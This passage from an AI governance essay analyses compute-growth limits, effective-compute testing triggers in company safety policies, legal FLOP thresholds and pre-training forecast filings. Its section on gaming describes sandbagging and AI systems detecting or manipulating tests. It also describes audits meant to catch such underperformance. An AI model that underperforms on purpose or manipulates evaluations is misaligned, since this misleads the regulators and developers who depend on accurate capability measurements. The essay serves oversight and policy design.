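| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 8.5 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.6 | 3.3 |

Cutting the step from 1.0 to 0.2 divides the expected gain and the slope error by five, but it only halves the bound, because the other error doesn't depend on step size and stays at 4 points. Steps below 0.2 help little, since halving the step again lowers the bound by about 1 point, while halving the other error lowers it by more than 3.

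One small step also adds very little information about the slope. If the regulator combines its earlier estimate with the measured gain, weighting each by its precision, a step of 0.2 reduces the slope's standard deviation only from 3 to 2.97. A step of a full order of magnitude reduces it to 2.4. Five steps of 0.2 reduce it to 2.2 if the regulator fits one line through all six models and the other error is benchmark noise that is independent for each model. The regulator should therefore keep the older models in the fit rather than compare each new one only with its predecessor.

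A regulator who changed the limit after every result would mostly be reacting to noise. Even if nothing unusual happens, the measured gain from a 0.2 step would be negative about a third of the time and more than double the expected 1.8 points about another third. Under a steadier rule, the regulator would refit the scaling law after each model but hold back the next step only if the measured gain exceeded the bound of 8.5 points. This should give a false alarm about once in twenty steps.

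Under such a rule, a sudden jump is easier to catch than a gradual change. A lead like o1's 15.5 points over GPT-4o would stand out at once. But if the slope doubled to 18 points beyond some amount of compute, each 0.2 step would add 3.6 points instead of 1.8. Measured against the last model before the change, the average excess would not pass the 6.6-point noise bound until the fourth step, which would take four years at one step a year. With the other error halved, two steps would be enough.

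If the other error comes from real differences between training runs, the surprises also add up. After five small steps, the total gain would have a standard deviation of √(3² + 5·4²), or 9.4 points, compared with 5 for a single large step. In exchange, the regulator can stop after any of the five steps, though it still needs the yearly allowance.

### Effective-compute triggers in company policies

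AI companies have used steps of this kind to decide when to test. They measured the steps in effective compute, which adjusts raw FLOP for better methods, much as Nardo's effective training footprint does.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required comprehensive testing for any model "notably more capable" than the last one tested this way. A model qualified if automated tests in risk-relevant domains showed an increase of 4x or more in effective compute, or if six months of finetuning and other ways of drawing out its abilities had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no metric for those improvements. If neither condition held, the model needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order it.

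OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a lower trigger for testing, any increase of more than 2x in effective compute. OpenAI also planned to test after any major algorithmic breakthrough, and otherwise as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability.

A 4x trigger is 0.60 orders of magnitude and a 2x trigger is 0.30. If effective compute and raw compute have the same slope, the 95% bounds from the example are 12.6 points for the 4x trigger and 9.5 points for the 2x trigger. With Barnett's figure for better methods, effective compute is growing about 15x a year, so a developer passes the 4x trigger roughly every six months and the 2x trigger roughly every three months.

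Neither trigger limited growth directly. At Anthropic, passing the trigger led to tests. If the company could not then show that a model was far enough below a dangerous level of capability, it had to act as though the model had reached that level and strengthen its safeguards. Under OpenAI's policy, a forecast could help stop development. In one of the policy's example scenarios, staff discover a better prompting technique and project, from updated scaling estimates, that a model still in training will reach "critical" cybersecurity risk within six months. OpenAI would then suspend that model's development until it had sufficient safeguards.

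OpenAI's plan also included tests during training, which would divide a large run into smaller steps. These tests are likely to underestimate the final model's capabilities because they take place before the learning rate has finished decaying and before reinforcement learning.

Both companies have since rewritten these policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it releases a model. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a "significantly more capable" model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The policy does not define "significantly" by a compute multiple. It still uses effective compute in a footnote on what would count as doubling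 the rate of AI progress. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth in a year.

OpenAI replaced its beta with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which apparently drops the 2x trigger. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers duties under laws such as the EU AI Act and explains that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

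Anthropic has found this forecasting difficult. Its first policy also called for a 6x buffer of effective compute between the models it had tested and a dangerous level of capability. In its review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it had relied on rough predictions because its techniques could not give confident ones. The company judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed buffer with a requirement for informal estimates. A regulator planning to use a 95% bound would need more confident predictions than Anthropic thought it could make at the time.

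### Legal thresholds and their revision

Governments have some experience revising compute figures, though only for thresholds that trigger duties. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. The European Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 1e26 FLOP. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Neither the European nor the Californian procedure has a formula that ties the new figure to measured capability, so setting it is a matter of judgement.

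According to Pistillo and colleagues, most estimates of training compute cover only the final pretraining run, whereas the EU AI Act also counts compute for synthetic data and finetuning before release. If a regulator fitted a curve using one count and set the limit using the other, it would permit the wrong increase in compute even if the forecast were accurate.

A fixed threshold can come to cover many more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast this effect in April 2025. It projected that the world's AI compute would grow about 4.1x a year, assigned 30 to 40% of that compute to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes as developers had done from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

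| Year | Total above 1e25 FLOP by year-end | Total above 1e26 FLOP by year-end | New models within 1 OOM of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

When applied to 2020 to 2023, the method produced intervals that contained every observed count. The medians are probably too low, because the database includes only notable models. They also don't represent the number of regulated models, since the laws exempt some models and may cover others that companies have modified.

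The last column shows why some people prefer a threshold relative to the largest existing model, which would keep a regulator's workload roughly constant. But such a threshold, like Hooker's moving threshold, can't slow growth. A growth limit would change the forecast, because under Nardo's ceiling no new model could exceed 1e26 FLOP before 2032.

### Adjusting a limit by measured capability

Readers of *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* discussed a more direct way to revise a limit. One suggested replacing the compute target with a basket of leading benchmarks and allowing average performance to rise by no more than a set percentage a year. The basket would reflect gains from algorithms and finetuning as well as compute. Nardo compared the idea to how economists measure inflation, and guessed that the best approach was to limit training compute directly and use the basket to adjust the limit.

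The same reader soon noticed that developers could move into new fields that the basket did not cover. The proposed remedy was to test existing large language models in each new field and let scores there rise from that starting level at the same rate as the rest of the basket. Changing the basket creates another problem. As Lewis argued about the ECI, a point gained on one set of benchmarks may not equal a point gained on another.

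Slowing compute growth can also offset only a small part of the progress from better methods. Compute growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year contributes 1.8 points, so if methods add 2 points more than expected in some year, even halting that growth would not fully offset the excess. The regulator would have to reduce the size of the largest permitted run or restrict something other than training compute.

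AI Futures Project takes the second approach in its August 2026 proposals. One option would require companies to use a minimum share of their compute, for example 70%, to serve outside customers, and another share, for example 25%, for safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave 5% for improving capabilities. The publication requirement is meant to discourage companies from using the safety share for capabilities work, since they would pay the full cost and share the benefit with competitors.

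The government would measure the best models, including internal ones, with something like the ECI and use the results to adjust the minimum shares. The group prefers to include private benchmarks, which are harder to game, and possibly to focus on risky abilities such as automating AI research. It suggests starting the safety share at about 5% and raising it once the rules seem to work.

A company that doubled its stock of chips could double the compute in its 5% and train a larger model, so this rule does not limit growth. Its advantage over a cap on the largest run is that it also restricts the experiments that lead to better methods. According to the proposal, a constant share gains most of its extra time at fairly low levels of capability, although it would be better to gain that time later. Regular measurement would let a government tighten the shares as models improve, but the proposal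 does not specify by how much.

### Forecasts filed before training

To refit a curve after each step, a regulator needs the developer's data and a record of what the developer expected. Before a large run begins, it could require the developer to file:

- the runs behind the forecast, including any left out of the fit
- the formula and its unrounded constants
- the planned training compute, with the method of counting
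- a predicted loss and predicted benchmark scores, each with a range
- the tools and inference compute that the tests will allow

After the run, the developer would add the measured results and the size of each error, in index points and as an equivalent amount of compute. It would also have to explain any result outside the predicted range.

Filing the forecast before measuring the result stops a developer from choosing a formula afterwards because it fits. It also puts failed forecasts on record, not only successes such as OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4.

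Over time, the regulator could use the filings to check whether developers' stated ranges are accurate. If their 95% bounds are correct, about one result in twenty should exceed its bound. Four or more in twenty would do so by chance less than 2% of the time, assuming the forecasts are independent, so that many would give the regulator good reason to widen the margins. With one frontier run a year, collecting twenty results would take two decades. The regulator could collect them much sooner by including forecasts from several developers and for medium-sized runs, although accuracy at medium scale doesn't guarantee accuracy at the frontier.

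Company policies already include parts of this process. OpenAI's beta framework called for monthly internal reports that included forecasts of risk. Anthropic's current policy requires each Risk Report to cover whether decisions since the last report to use new models internally still seem reasonable. No government appears to require a numerical forecast of capability before training.

### Gaming, secrecy and delay

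Under stepwise release, a developer benefits from a low test score, because a small measured gain makes a larger next step look safe. At 9 points per order of magnitude of compute, hiding 3 points would make it look safe to use about 2.2 times as much compute. A developer could do this by training a model to underperform on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. AI Futures Project thinks such cheating is probably detectable. Auditors could finetune the model on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability, and use AI systems to search the developer's research records for signs of such training.

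A filed forecast would help here, since the developer would have to explain a score far below its own prediction. The developer could also file a low forecast, but anyone with the list of runs could refit the curve and challenge it. Models might also underperform without the developer's knowledge. Anthropic declines to guarantee some of its safety goals partly because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

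The data needed to check a forecast are also commercially valuable, because a table of model sizes, training text and losses could show competitors how efficient a developer's methods are. AI Futures Project proposes giving independent auditors employee-level access, and suggests that AI systems could do some of the auditing because a company can wipe their memories afterwards. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers who see a nearly unredacted Risk Report and publish comments on it. This review is automatic only when a report covers highly capable models and its public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request an outside review of any report, but that review may stay private. Confidential filing would protect trade secrets, but fewer people could look for mistakes like those in the Chinchilla fit.

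Good tests also take time. Anthropic originally tested every three months and once finished three days late. Some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to test more often but less thoroughly. If the limit allowed one step a year, six months of testing would be manageable. At the current pace, effective compute would grow about fourfold in six months, so the regulator would have to make developers wait for the results before starting the next run.

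A test result also goes out of date, because developers keep improving models after training. Ho and colleagues attribute about 7 points a year to better methods of all kinds. If improvements to existing models accounted for half of that, a six-month-old score would be 1.75 points too low, about as much as the expected gain from a 0.2 step. The regulator therefore needs to retest existing models at fixed intervals, even when nobody has trained a new one.

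This approach also needs a rule for when an improved model counts as new. Pistillo and colleagues note that California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a covered model as new once a developer finetuned it with more than 3e25 FLOP. That threshold would cover large finetuning runs but not gains from better prompting, tools or inference compute, which need no further training.
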